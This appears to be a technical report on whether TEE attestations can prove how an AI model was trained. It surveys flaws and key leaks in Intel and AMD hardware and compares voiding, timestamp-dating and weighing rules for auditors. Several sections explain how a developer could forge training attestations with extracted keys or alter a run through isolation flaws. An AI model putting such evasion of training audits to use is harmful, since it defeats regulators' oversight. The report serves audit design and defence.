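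An auditor of training runs could apply the same idea more easily by asking the developer to register its training servers before a run starts. The auditor could then reject keys stolen from anyone else's machines. Registration would not protect against a developer who extracts the key from a registered server, unless an independent party has custody of the hardware.

### How long known flaws stay trusted

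Public flaws should be easier to handle than secret leaks, since everybody knows about them. The most detailed evidence on how quickly verifiers react comes from *SoK* (often called SGX.Fail), by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. They measured how long fixes took to reach computers, then attacked two commercial products to see what the delay allowed.

The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six computer and motherboard makers and searched the files for new microcode. Of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates they found, about 5,300 were the first to fix a particular SGX flaw on a particular device. They then counted the days from the public disclosure of each of six flaws to the release of these fixes. The typical maker took 52 days to cover half of its products. HP was fastest, at 25 days, and Lenovo slowest, at 125.

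Those figures are optimistic, because the team left out products that never received a fix and counted a device as covered once a download existed, even if the owner never installed it. Makers had also removed some old updates from their websites. But the study covers a period when the older SGX machines could regain full status only through a BIOS update. Intel has since enabled the operating system to load some fixes on newer platforms in a way that attestation can detect, so a well-run data centre can probably regain it sooner.

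The first product was Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. All of its enclaves share one master secret, the consensus seed, which can decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Any machine that passes attestation receives a copy. The researchers bought an ordinary HPE server with a processor vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposes enclave data, and registered it as a node. Intel's attestation service still rated the server as trusted, so the network sent the seed to the server, and the researchers extracted both the seed and the server's attestation key. That key would have let them forge attestations from outside SGX.

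SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the project's website, dates the events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report ÆPIC Leak to Intel privately |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team confirms that it affects Secret Network and warns the developers |
| 4 October 2022 | The developers stop all new registrations |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery starts for some platforms |
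| January 2023 | Planned recovery for popular servers and desktops |

For eight weeks after the flaw became public, anybody could join Secret Network with a vulnerable machine. Source code for the attack was available by then. Intel had originally planned the recovery for 7 March 2023, almost seven months after disclosure, and moved it to an earlier date only after the SGX.Fail team got in touch. The exposure ended when Secret Network's developers, as the relying party, revoked their own access key at Intel's attestation service, so that no new node could get a signed result. They later readmitted processor types without the flaw.

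Nobody knows whether someone else took the seed first. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could have prepared a machine without leaving a record on the blockchain. An attacker who obtained the sealed seed before the freeze could also finish extracting it at any time afterward. The network eventually moved to a new seed, which protects new transactions but can't make the old ones private again.

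The second product, CyberLink's PowerDVD, plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs and keeps the disc keys inside an SGX enclave. Its key server accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date. The researchers used Foreshadow, an attack public since 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor. They then ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX, signed a false quote for it, and received the disc keys from the company's server. Intel had withdrawn its approval of the machine years earlier, but CyberLink had chosen to ignore that. SGX.Fail predicted that CyberLink would keep accepting such machines, because the company couldn't require every film viewer to update a BIOS.

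Intel handled the next major flaw, Downfall, somewhat faster. Downfall leaks data from processor registers, and many Xeon processors in cloud data centres were vulnerable. On 8 August 2023, the day the flaw became public, Intel offered updated attestation data through its new "early" setting. Verifiers who requested that data could reject unpatched machines immediately, though Intel's own attestation service was not due to enforce the change for everyone until later in the year.

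Downfall became public after an embargo of nearly 12 months. A training run that finished on a vulnerable Xeon in March 2023 could have received the best available status even though Intel had known of the flaw for about half a year. Today's default setting adds a 12-month delay, so if another flaw had an equally long embargo, almost two years would pass between Intel learning of it and a check failing under the default rules.

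### The case for and against grace periods

The BIOS measurements support Intel's reason for delaying enforcement. Half of a typical maker's products still lacked a fix after 52 days, so enforcement on the first day would have locked out many customers who had no fix to install. Operators also need time to test a BIOS update, since a bad one can damage a machine. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* notes that relying parties differ in risk tolerance and offers software for writing a custom policy.

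However, a grace period gives attackers time to exploit a published flaw on machines that still pass attestation. The damage can also outlast the period, as with the consensus seed, because one successful registration was enough to obtain it. van Schaik and colleagues recommend that developers prepare a recovery plan, press Intel for earlier dates, and limit access to known participants while a flaw is open. They acknowledge that the choice is hard for a company with millions of ordinary customers.

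The availability argument for delaying stricter rules mostly doesn't apply to stored training attestations. An auditor reviewing a finished run has no service to keep online and can apply the strictest rules on the day of disclosure without cutting off anyone's access.

Developers who are partway through a training run when a flaw becomes public deserve some allowance. If the news comes in the third week of a six-week run, the developer may have to choose between stopping the run and finishing it on a machine whose attestations will report it as out of date. A regulator might reasonably accept the second option if the developer reported the problem at the time and the flaw couldn't have altered the weights. The regulator can then record the exception and the reasons for it. If a default setting returns UpToDate instead, the reader can't tell that anyone made an exception.

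### Errors in the vendor's data and tools

Even a verifier that refreshes everything on time depends on the manufacturer to publish correct data. In mid-2025, the TCB-R 19 files were too strict. In a forum post, Scott_R_Intel told infrastructure providers to obtain new PCK certificates after the correction, and customers with caches to refresh both the certificates and TCB Info. A verifier whose operator missed the post could go on downgrading properly patched machines even after the files were corrected. The August correction also covered only three processor families, including 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable, and left other affected products for later.

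A more dangerous error occurred during the Downfall recovery. Intel identifies each processor type by a string of digits and letters, which can be typed in upper or lower case. For a short time, Intel's service returned the updated file for one spelling and the old, insecure file for the other. Two verifiers checking the same quote could have reached different results if one used a capital A and the other a lowercase one. Both files had valid Intel signatures, so neither verifier would have seen a warning. Only comparing copies would have revealed the conflict, and there was no independent archive of Intel's files.

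Verification software can also lose information that the data contains. The gaps in Intel's lists of advisory identifiers first appeared with TCB-R 18. Before it had a corrected library ready, Intel changed the data for TCB-R 20 to work around the fault, and Intel (2025) set out what users would then see:

| TDX module | Rest of the platform | Advisory list after the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Up to date | Correct |
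| Out of date | Up to date | Some advisories missing |
| Up to date | Out of date | Some advisories repeated |
| Out of date | Out of date | Correct |

The workaround did not cover the case where only the module is out of date. The November 2025 training run discussed earlier is such a case under TCB-R 21, so a verifier with the faulty library might omit the advisory about the race condition.

A medium-severity advisory that Intel published in August 2026, INTEL-SA-01421, appears to describe the same fault (Intel, 2026). It concerns security information omitted in versions 1.14 to 1.23 of Intel's attestation software. An auditor with a saved result from one of those versions should run the original quote through a newer version before deciding that a flaw was harmless.

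## Which flaws cast doubt on runs that are already finished?

Suppose the auditor's data and software are in order, and they show that the machine behind a training attestation had a flaw or that somebody has extracted its key. What this means for the run depends on whether the flaw could have let somebody alter the run while it was happening, and whether it could let somebody fabricate a record of a run afterwards.

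The two questions have different time limits. Nobody can now tamper with a run that ended in March 2026, so a flaw matters to the first question only if the machine had it during the run and somebody could have exploited it then. The second question stays open for as long as anyone relies on the attestation, because somebody who steals a key years later can still use it to forge a report about the run.

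### Five kinds of flaw

Most research on TEE flaws deals with cloud customers and blockchains. Applied to training runs, it gives roughly this classification:

| Kind of flaw | Could it have altered the run? | Could it produce a false record later? |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak only | No | No |
| Broken isolation | Yes, if the machine had the flaw during the run | Yes, on a machine that still has the flaw |
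| Leaked attestation key | Not by itself | Yes, at the patch level of the stolen key |
| Leaked root secret | Not by itself | Yes, at any patch level |
| Faulty verifier | No | No, but a false record may pass |

A flaw that only leaks data harms the developer more than the auditor. Shen and Qin's survey of earlier attacks includes one that recovers the input data of neural networks running inside a TEE. Such an attack could expose a developer's valuable training data, but the weights and the digests would still be correct.

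An auditor has to know which data a flaw could leak before treating it as only a data leak. SGX.Fail, for example, used ÆPIC Leak to extract a server's attestation key. A leak might also expose the session key that protects traffic between the processor and a GPU. A host that had this key during the run might be able to change the traffic, and the flaw would then count as broken isolation.

Broken isolation is the only kind of flaw that directly threatens the weights. CacheWarp, for example, lets the host of an AMD machine roll back and corrupt the state of a running guest virtual machine, and StackWarp can divert a guest's program or corrupt its data. An attacker could use such a flaw to make a training run skip a data filter, or to replace the weights just before the enclave hashes them, and the hardware would then sign a false statement with its genuine key.

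An owner could also do this long after the supposed run, by keeping an unpatched server and attacking the approved training program on it. But the hardware would still sign the report with its real version numbers, which show that the machine lacks the fix. According to Shen and Qin, AMD raised these numbers when it fixed flaws of this kind, so a verifier that requires the fixed version will reject the late fabrication, along with every honest report from before the fix.

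Version numbers don't help with every isolation flaw. Takekoshi and colleagues, whose work Shen and Qin summarise, showed that a malicious host can get its own code into a guest's kernel without changing the startup measurement. The Ritual engineer adds in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a real SEV-SNP machine. For this flaw, the auditor has to find out what the startup measurement on the platform covers.

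A stolen key doesn't alter a run that took place inside a TEE, but it lets its holder forge a report for a run that didn't. If the stolen key is an attestation key, the forged report has to match the patch level that the key belongs to. A forger with a root secret can choose the patch level too.

A faulty verifier is the cheapest problem to put right, because it leaves the original evidence as good or bad as it was before.

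### How far back a stolen AMD secret reaches

AMD wanted each server's signing key to change with every security update, so that somebody who broke old firmware couldn't sign as new firmware. Shen and Qin describe how Milan processors do this. The chip treats its root secret, or root seed, as the secret for version 255, the highest number available. Hashing it once gives the secret for version 254, hashing that gives the secret for version 253, and so on down:

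```
s255 = root secret
...
s9 = h(s10)      # 246 hashes from the root
s8 = h(s9)       # 247
s7 = h(s8)       # 248
s6 = h(s7)       # 249
```

A chip running version 8 passes *s8* to its firmware. Someone who steals *s8* can hash it once to get *s7* and twice to get *s6*. Getting *s9* would require reversing the hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Someone who obtains the secret for one firmware version can therefore compute the keys for earlier versions, but not later ones. Suppose a server signed a training report in 2025 while running version 6, and its operator later updated it to version 8. If somebody breaks version 8 in 2027 and obtains *s8*, they can compute *s6* and, from it, the key that signed the 2025 report. They can then forge reports that look exactly like that one, even though the server was never compromised during the run and its operator installed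 every update.

A forger who can obtain older keys can also choose a firmware version that fits the date of the run. Otherwise, the version might expose the forgery. An auditor would have good reason to be suspicious if a report about a 2025 run listed firmware that AMD released in 2026.

How much doubt a theft casts on finished runs depends on what the thief obtains. Asad and colleagues point out that a signing key for one version doesn't reveal the key for any other version. Only the secrets in the chain, from which the chip computes its signing keys, expose the keys for earlier versions.

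Milan actually uses three chains, for the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, and each starts from the output of the one before it. The published algorithm implies that someone who controls the boot loader at version 8 can compute keys for every version of the SEV firmware and microcode, combined with boot loader version 8 or older. High version numbers for the other two components therefore provide no reassurance after a boot-loader compromise.

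AMD built in this access to older keys on purpose. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) says that a chip can compute its signing key for any version up to the current one, so that secrets can migrate from an older version to the current one. The host can also tell an updated machine to keep signing with an older version's key for a while, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificate. An honest report then lists both the key's version and the version running, but a forger can fill in both fields.

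An auditor can't detect the forgery from certificate dates either. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) explains that AMD generates each certificate on request, with a start date one day earlier. An auditor who downloads a 2025 report's certificate in 2027 therefore gets one dated 2027, whether or not the report is genuine.

Some cloud providers use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, whose certificates don't identify the chip. According to AMD's firmware specification, AMD derives this key from the version numbers and a secret belonging to the provider, so a leak from one machine could apparently cast doubt on reports from the provider's whole fleet at that version.

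### Intel's keys reach back too

Intel's design works in much the same way. Anati (2016), an Intel engineer, explains in the talk *TEE* that each new SVN for the firmware or hardware produces new provisioning and sealing keys, through a one-way function of the chip's root key. A sealing key encrypts data that an enclave wants to store outside protected memory. Each version can obtain the sealing keys of older versions but not those of newer ones. Older keys remain available because an upgraded enclave has to be able to open the data that its predecessor saved, according to a paper by Anati, Gueron and colleagues on SGX's original design.

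Anati's talk states the rule only for sealing keys, but the keys behind attestation follow it too. An SGX processor will derive a provisioning key for its current version or any earlier one. According to *DCAP attestation framework*, documentation from the confidential-computing company enclaive, Intel's certification enclave can therefore sign with the PCK of a lower processor version when no certificate exists for the current one. An attacker who steals one PCK is limited to its patch level, but one who can break into the certification enclave should be able to get the keys for older levels too.

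A second key signs the individual quotes. Intel derives it from the quoting enclave's sealing key at the current patch level. Because an enclave can also derive sealing keys for earlier patch levels, a compromised quoting enclave could presumably recompute the keys that signed older quotes, although Intel's documentation doesn't say so. A forger with the right PCK wouldn't need the old key, since the PCK can certify a new one.

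A forger who uses a new signing key might leave a trace, though. Intel's quoting enclave regenerates the same signing key until one of the version numbers behind it changes, so two quotes from one server at the same patch level should normally have the same key. An auditor who kept several quotes can compare them. A mismatch wouldn't prove forgery, because the owner can also change the key by resetting a value in the BIOS, and a forged quote would still match if the forger stole the original key.

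Intel has also had a root secret leak. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, a researcher named Ermolov read out an SGX root key on Gemini Lake Celerons, which are low-cost PC processors. The PCK derives partly from that key. Nobody trains large models on these chips, but a policy that accepts any genuine SGX processor might accept a forged attestation from one.

### Signatures that protect the past

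Cryptographers have long known how to prevent a stolen signing key from being used to forge older signatures. *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a method that divides a key's life into numbered periods but keeps the same public key throughout. At the end of each period, the signer uses a one-way function to compute the next secret key from the current one, then deletes the current one. Every signature includes its period number. Someone who steals the key during period 8 can sign for that period and later ones, but not for earlier periods.

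| Secret stolen at number 8 | Exposed | Still safe |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's hash chain (versions) | 8 and below | 9 and above |
| Forward-secure signature (periods) | 8 and above | 7 and below |

The vendors' choice makes sense for their main customers. A bank checking a cloud server today needs to know that somebody who broke last year's firmware can't imitate this year's. It doesn't care about last year's reports, but an auditor with a stored training attestation needs old reports to remain trustworthy too.

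Forward security depends on deleting old secret keys, but the chip has to keep its root secret for as long as it works. A training enclave could run a forward-secure scheme in software, with the hardware attesting to the scheme's public key at the start. But anyone who later obtained the root secret could attest to a different public key and present it as the original. The auditor would still need outside evidence, such as a timestamp, that the genuine public key existed before the leak.

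The enclave has to delete old keys itself, and stay isolated while it does so, because a developer who plans to rewrite the record would prefer to keep copies. Bellare and Miner instead assume an honest signer who wants old keys gone.

Shen and Qin discuss a change that would remove new firmware's deliberate access to older keys, although the root secret would still determine every key. Future chips could mix a measurement of the firmware into the key derivation, so that altered firmware would produce the wrong keys. New firmware could then no longer compute its predecessors' keys, and AMD would have to give up the migration feature that depends on this ability.

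### The root secret of EPYC Milan

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that extracts Milan's root secret. They tested it on an EPYC 7413. The first part, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor under old firmware, and the second, BadFuse, obtains the root secret. The attacker needs administrator rights over the host and its firmware but doesn't have to open the case. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker, because its threat model includes a hostile host.

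Someone who holds the secret can forge reports with any version, measurement and contents, but the forged reports still carry the identity of the chip that the secret came from. The owner of a Milan server can therefore use the attack to forge reports about what that server ran in the past, but not to impersonate another company's server.

The two sides disagree about whether this calls for a response:

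| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January | Shen and Qin report MilanLaunchy to AMD |
| 8 April | They report BadFuse |
| 29 April | AMD replies that its internal expert sees no need for action on BadFuse |
| 12 May | AMD publishes security brief AMD-SB-3045 on MilanLaunchy |

In its reply, quoted in Shen and Qin's appendix, AMD argues that BadFuse works only after MilanLaunchy, and that MilanLaunchy exploits a vulnerability that was already public. AMD's security brief, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack "previously mitigated in 2021" and states that it can't work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. The brief doesn't mention the extraction of the root secret.

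AMD is right that a server running current firmware isn't vulnerable to MilanLaunchy. But the owner of a Milan server can reinstall the old firmware, because the part of the chip that loads it is permanent and, according to Shen and Qin, has no protection against rollback. They explain that the 2021 mitigation relied on attestation, since a rolled-back machine could sign only with the keys of old versions and a verifier would notice. AMD's argument for doing nothing about BadFuse depends on this check, but BadFuse defeats it, because whoever has the root secret can sign as any version.

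The reply is more convincing when the administrator is honest and the threat comes from outside. The researchers' argument is stronger for a training audit in which the developer runs the server. They have also published their exploit code, so a server's owner wouldn't need to repeat the research.

Milan reports were already open to doubt before 2026. Shen and Qin cite a 2021 attack by Buhren and colleagues that could load malicious firmware with the maximum version number on three generations of AMD processors, including Milan's, and extract the secrets behind their signing keys. Because of the hash chain, an attacker with the secret for the highest version can derive the secrets for all lower versions. The 2021 attack required physical access and laboratory skill, while the 2026 attack requires neither. A developer with a good laboratory could therefore have forged Milan reports for almost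 as long as Milan processors have produced them.

With the root secret, a forger can also compute keys for firmware that AMD hasn't released. It isn't clear whether AMD would certify those keys. One part of its certificate specification allows customers to fetch certificates in advance for unreleased versions, but according to another, the service rejects any version number above the latest.

The chips' secrets may exist outside the chips. Through the same service, AMD can certify the key of any of its SEV-SNP chips at any past version on request, so it presumably keeps the secrets or something equivalent. A theft from AMD could then affect every chip whose secret was in the stolen files. There is no public sign that this has happened.

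### What TEE.fail exposed

TEE.fail, the physical attack published in October 2025, used second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues' summary of the work. Earlier research had cited about $170,000. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes. WireTap, published four weeks earlier, was a related attack on older Intel servers and took up to 45 minutes.

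The results differ between manufacturers:

| System | What the researchers obtained | What it means for a training attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The PCK of a server that Intel rated UpToDate | Forged quotes with any contents |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Signing keys that software inside a protected virtual machine was using | Forged signatures from that software, but no forged AMD reports |
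| NVIDIA confidential computing | Acceptance of a GPU attestation from another computer | A genuine GPU token attached to a false run |

The team forged Intel quotes that contained nonsense measurements but still passed verification at the highest trust level. Intel revoked the stolen key and lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected.

The researchers took keys from inside a virtual machine on a current, fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. That could still matter for training, because a training program might create its own signing key, have the hardware attest to it once, and then sign checkpoints itself to avoid requesting a hardware report for each one. An attacker who extracted that key could forge any of the checkpoint signatures, even though the AMD report would still be genuine.

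The NVIDIA result required no flaw in the GPU. The researchers forged the Intel part of the evidence, which was supposed to show which computer the GPU belonged to. They then ran two AI-related applications, a tool for hosting notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. Training attestations also depend on the processor, because only the evidence it signs shows that the GPU took part in the run. If the processor's key leaks, a valid GPU token no longer helps show this, because it could come from another machine.

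TEE.fail only reads memory. Intel (2025) says a related attack, Battering RAM, can also write to memory that SGX is supposed to protect. It could therefore have altered a run in progress. Intel says an integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 gives extra protection against such attacks. An auditor worried about tampering during the run should find out whether the developer had that mode switched on.

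No update will close the gap on existing servers. Chuang and colleagues trace it to Intel's decision to give its servers weaker memory encryption than its earlier PC chips had, in order to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't currently realistic. Intel doesn't plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability, so an auditor who searches a vulnerability database may find no entry for either.

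### When the suspect owns the machine

Intel and AMD fairly describe what they sold when they call physical attacks out of scope. Intel published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before TEE.fail, and now tells relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

The exclusion also makes sense for a cloud customer. Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP trusts the cloud company as the physical host of the machine but not as the operator of the software. The distinction is reasonable because physical attacks are harder to hide. A rogue administrator can attack through software, alone and remotely, while a physical attacker has to bring equipment into a guarded building, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres, which have armed guards, biometric checks and six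 layers of physical access control, and argues that an attack there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. A large cloud company would also be risking its whole business by deceiving one customer.

These reasons mostly disappear when a developer trains on its own servers and an auditor wants to check the developer's claims. The guards work for the developer, so nobody has to break in or hurry. Equipment for $1,000 costs very little compared with training a large model, and the developer may gain a lot, for instance if a regulator would block a model trained on forbidden data. A few employees would still have to keep the secret, and the risk that one of them reports it deters cheating somewhat, but that deterrent doesn't depend on the TEE.

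An attestation from hardware in the developer's sole custody therefore gives only weak assurance against cheating by that developer, even when every version number is current and no key is on a revocation list. It still has some value if the auditor trusts the company but worries about an outside intruder or a single dishonest engineer without access to the server room, because the exclusion of physical attacks matters little in those cases.

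Renting machines helps only if the developer can show that it rented them. According to the Ritual engineer, a TDX quote from Google's cloud contains no signature from Google, and somebody who ran Google's published firmware on a machine at home would get a quote that looks the same. A developer who claims to have trained in Google's cloud might therefore need other evidence, such as Google's own records. Google was reportedly working on a fix when the essay appeared. Microsoft's Azure does add its own endorsement, but its chain of evidence is much more complicated.

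It still matters who holds the server after the run ends. A cloud customer needs the host to behave only until the work is finished, but an auditor needs the key to stay secret for as long as the attestation counts as evidence, and the server may leave the data centre in that time. A factory reset before disposal should help on a multi-processor Intel server. AMD's root secret is permanent, so the owner would have to destroy the chip or keep it locked away. If a developer sells its old AMD servers instead, a buyer who extracts the secret could forge attestations in the developer's name, and the developer could blame the buyer for any genuine but embarrassing attestation.

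## Should an old attestation be judged by what was known then or by what is known now?

A training attestation can pass every check on the day a run ends and fail one two years later, because somebody has found a flaw in the processor or the manufacturer has revoked the key. An auditor could respond in at least three ways:

| Rule | Verdict on the old attestation | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Voiding | It no longer counts, and the developer has to repeat the run | A signature deserves only the trust its signer deserves today, and the developer can repeat the run |
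| Dating | It still counts if the signature is older than the compromise | A later theft can't affect an earlier signature, and the auditor can date both |
| Weighing | It counts for less than before | False attestations are likelier in some circumstances than in others, and the auditor can estimate by how much |

Imamura proposes voiding for attested software audits. Dating comes from electronic signatures on documents, and weighing is ordinary reasoning about evidence. Applying any of the three to training runs extends the original idea.

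### Voiding and rerunning

In Imamura's scheme, a developer obtains an audit certificate once, before deploying the software, and reuses it for every deployment. The certificate needs no nonce because nobody uses it to show that a machine is currently in good order. But reuse is safe only while the TCB behind the certificate remains trusted. Once a TCB recovery revokes that TCB version, the certificate fails verification, and the developer must rerun the computation on the repaired platform.

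Ordinary certificate software also tends to check certificates as of the present. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates and revocation lists, describes an algorithm that checks a certificate against the current date and time. Support for checks against a past date is optional.

The voiding rule is easy to apply because the auditor doesn't have to date anything or judge anyone's honesty. It also deals with flaws that break isolation, since the repeated run takes place on a machine without the known flaw.

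The cost of repeating a computation depends on the computation. Imamura's prototype ran a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script, and anyone can repeat both for almost nothing. A large training run takes weeks on expensive hardware. Intel began three TCB recoveries affecting TDX between May 2025 and February 2026, so a developer who followed the rule strictly might have had to repeat a run from April 2025 three times in under a year.

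Repeating the run may not restore the lost evidence either. Imamura notes that unless the build process gives identical output each time, a rebuilt program can differ from the one in use, and the developer then has to deploy the new version. A second training run can likewise end with slightly different weights. The new attestation then covers only the new model, not the one customers have been using since 2025.

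### Dating the signature

Most people rely on the dating rule when they install software. A publisher signs its installer, and an independent authority adds a timestamp. The installer's signature stays valid after the publisher's certificate expires, because the timestamp shows that the publisher signed before it expired. If a thief steals the publisher's key in May, the certificate authority can date the revocation to May. Releases timestamped in March then remain valid, while malware the thief signs in June fails verification.

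*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, describes how such a timestamp works. The developer sends the authority a hash of the signature. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key it uses only for timestamping, and returns it as a token. The authority checks the length of the hash but doesn't otherwise examine it, and the token doesn't name the requester.

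A developer can therefore timestamp a confidential training attestation without revealing anything about the run. But the authority would also stamp a forged report, so the token proves only that the report existed by a certain time.

An auditor who later finds that the manufacturer has revoked the signing key can apply the test that Adams and colleagues give in an appendix. Somewhat condensed, it is:

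```
t = time in the token
accept the signature if
    the token is genuine and covers this signature
    and  cert.start <= t <= cert.end
    and  (cert is not revoked  or  t < revocation date)
```

The token has to cover the hardware's signature, because a timestamp on the weights alone shows only that the weights existed in March 2026. The developer could still have forged the report about them in 2028.

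Together with a nonce from the auditor, which sets the earliest possible date, the token confines the signature to a known period.

*Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, turns this idea into a full procedure for advanced electronic signatures. The European Union's *List of reference standards and specifications for qualified validation services* refers to this procedure. The procedure's central concept is proof of existence, which is evidence that an object existed at a particular date and time.

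A 2021 draft of the standard works through an example with five events, in this order:

1. An authority issues a certificate.
2. Its owner signs a document.
3. A timestamp authority stamps the signature.
4. The certificate's issuer revokes it.
5. Somebody tries to validate the signature.

A basic check, which ignores the timestamp, returns INDETERMINATE. A check that uses the timestamp returns TOTAL-PASSED, because the signature existed before the revocation. Without proof that a signature from a revoked key existed before the revocation, ETSI treats it as undecided rather than false, because nobody can tell whether it is genuine.

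An auditor who applies the dating rule still uses today's knowledge to decide which past date matters. Under ETSI's draft, the validator uses the most recent revocation information available and works backwards from the present. Each time the validator finds a revoked certificate or a weakened algorithm, it moves the validation time back. A signature passes if there is proof that it existed before the date where this process ends.

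### Which date counts

A revocation list can contain two dates for the same key. Cooper explains that the revocation date is when the issuer processed the revocation. The optional invalidity date is when the key is known or suspected to have been compromised, which can be much earlier. In the standard, Cooper strongly encourages issuers to publish the invalidity date when they have it.

The test in RFC 3161 uses the revocation date, which is too late if a thief had the key for months before anyone noticed. An auditor should use the invalidity date where there is one.

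Issuers don't all fill in these fields the same way. *CA/Revocation Reasons*, a website certificate policy from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, tells issuers to move the revocation date itself back if they learn that the key was compromised earlier. Mozilla acknowledges that this departs from the general standard. An auditor must therefore find out which convention a chip manufacturer follows before comparing its dates with a timestamp.

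Adams and colleagues also mention that a policy can give signers a fixed period to report a compromised key, and that a signature may not count as final until that period ends. A regulator could use such a deadline to stop a developer from disowning an embarrassing training attestation years later by claiming that its key had leaked. But the deadline shouldn't stop the auditor from arguing that the key was compromised, because the developer may be the one who extracted it.

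AMD dates each certificate from when somebody requests it, which causes a different problem. If a developer timestamps a genuine report in 2025 and the auditor first downloads the certificate in 2027, the timestamp is older than the certificate, so the report fails the test in RFC 3161. ETSI's draft gives the result FAILED, with the reason NOT_YET_VALID, when a signature is provably older than an otherwise acceptable certificate. A developer can avoid this by downloading the certificate when the run ends and storing it with the report.

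### Keeping a timestamp alive

A timestamp is itself a signature and can fail for the same reasons as any other. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) addresses this for archives that have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. Before an old timestamp weakens, the archive obtains a new one that covers it. In the resulting chain, each timestamp must have been valid when the next one was made, and the last must still be valid when the auditor checks it.

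If only the timestamp's signature is at risk, the archive can renew it without touching the original data. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to rehash all the original data with a stronger function. That is easy for a few training reports, but if the record also covers the training data directly, somebody has to keep the whole dataset and read it again.

One timestamp can cover many reports. The archive hashes each report, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left for the authority to stamp. With 4,096 reports from a large training cluster, twelve other hashes are enough to connect any report to the stamped hash. The archive can delete some reports without affecting the evidence for the rest.

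The timestamp authority's key can also be compromised. According to Adams and colleagues, no token signed with that key, old or new, can then be trusted without other evidence to separate genuine tokens from backdated ones. They suggest keeping an audit trail of every token the authority issues, or getting tokens from two authorities. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping two evidence records that use different authorities and different algorithms, because an algorithm or authority may later turn out to have been unreliable.

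Even when an authority revokes a certificate only because it is retiring the key, it has to state the reason. Earlier tokens stay valid if it gives an ordinary reason, such as having closed the service. If it gives none, Adams and colleagues require verifiers to treat every token from that key as invalid.

ETSI (2025) publishes operating requirements that independent bodies can use to assess timestamp providers. But a well-known signature scheme may not give reliable dates. Mets and Parsovs (2019), in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, argue that Estonia's scheme doesn't in practice meet the legal requirement to establish when somebody signed a document, although many lawyers and technologists believe it proves this reliably. An auditor should check what the timestamp on a training report covers and who issued it.

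### Where hardware differs from software signing

The dating rule works well for software because a key is usually stolen at a particular time, and the publisher had sole control of it until then. ETSI's draft treats weak algorithms similarly. The validator assumes that the owner controlled the key until the date when experts stopped accepting the algorithm.

A flaw in a processor is often there from the day the manufacturer ships it. The November 2025 run discussed earlier used TDX module 1.5.16, and Intel announced in February 2026 that this version had a race condition. A timestamp from November 2025 would prove that the report existed three months before the announcement. But the race condition was already in the module during the run, and host software might have used it to change the weights. The hardware would then have signed a false report with its genuine key, and the timestamp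 would still be correct.

If an auditor applied ETSI's backward search to a flaw that breaks isolation, the search would go back to the release of the first affected version, and only signatures older than that release would pass. Every run on an affected version must have happened after that release, so the dating rule gives the auditor no reason to accept any of these runs.

The usual revocation data doesn't help with this either. A revocation list can give an invalidity date for a key, but Intel's TCB Info doesn't include the date a flaw became exploitable. Its tcbDate depends on when Intel published its advisories, not on when the flaws appeared.

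Even for stolen keys, the auditor often can't establish when theft became possible. It was possible by the time the flaw was published, but it may have been possible earlier. Intel knew of ÆPIC Leak and Downfall for months before the public did, and someone else may have found either flaw earlier and kept quiet. A large AI developer could probably have afforded a physical attack even before TEE.fail made such attacks cheap in October 2025.

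Training attestations also differ from software signatures in who might cheat. A software publisher normally wants its old signatures to remain trustworthy and is the victim if its signing key is stolen. The owner of a machine that produces training attestations may be the one who extracts the key, and would then have no reason to report when that happened.

What people knew at the time is still relevant to judging the developer's conduct. If a developer's server was UpToDate in November 2025, a regulator would have little reason to penalise it for a flaw that nobody had announced. But to determine whether the weights came from the stated data, the auditor should use everything learned since then.

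### Three runs on one server

The three rules give different answers even for runs on the same machine. Consider an invented server whose signing key an attacker can extract only by reaching the hardware:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | An independent hosting company installs the server, new from the factory, and rents it to a developer |
| 15 March 2025 | Run A ends, and the developer has its report timestamped that day |
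| 1 June 2025 | The developer buys the server and moves it into its own building |
| 10 September 2025 | Run B ends, and the developer has its report timestamped that day |
| 20 November 2025 | The manufacturer revokes the key and gives 1 August as the invalidity date |
| May 2026 | The developer presents a report on run C, which it says ended in April 2025, with no timestamp |

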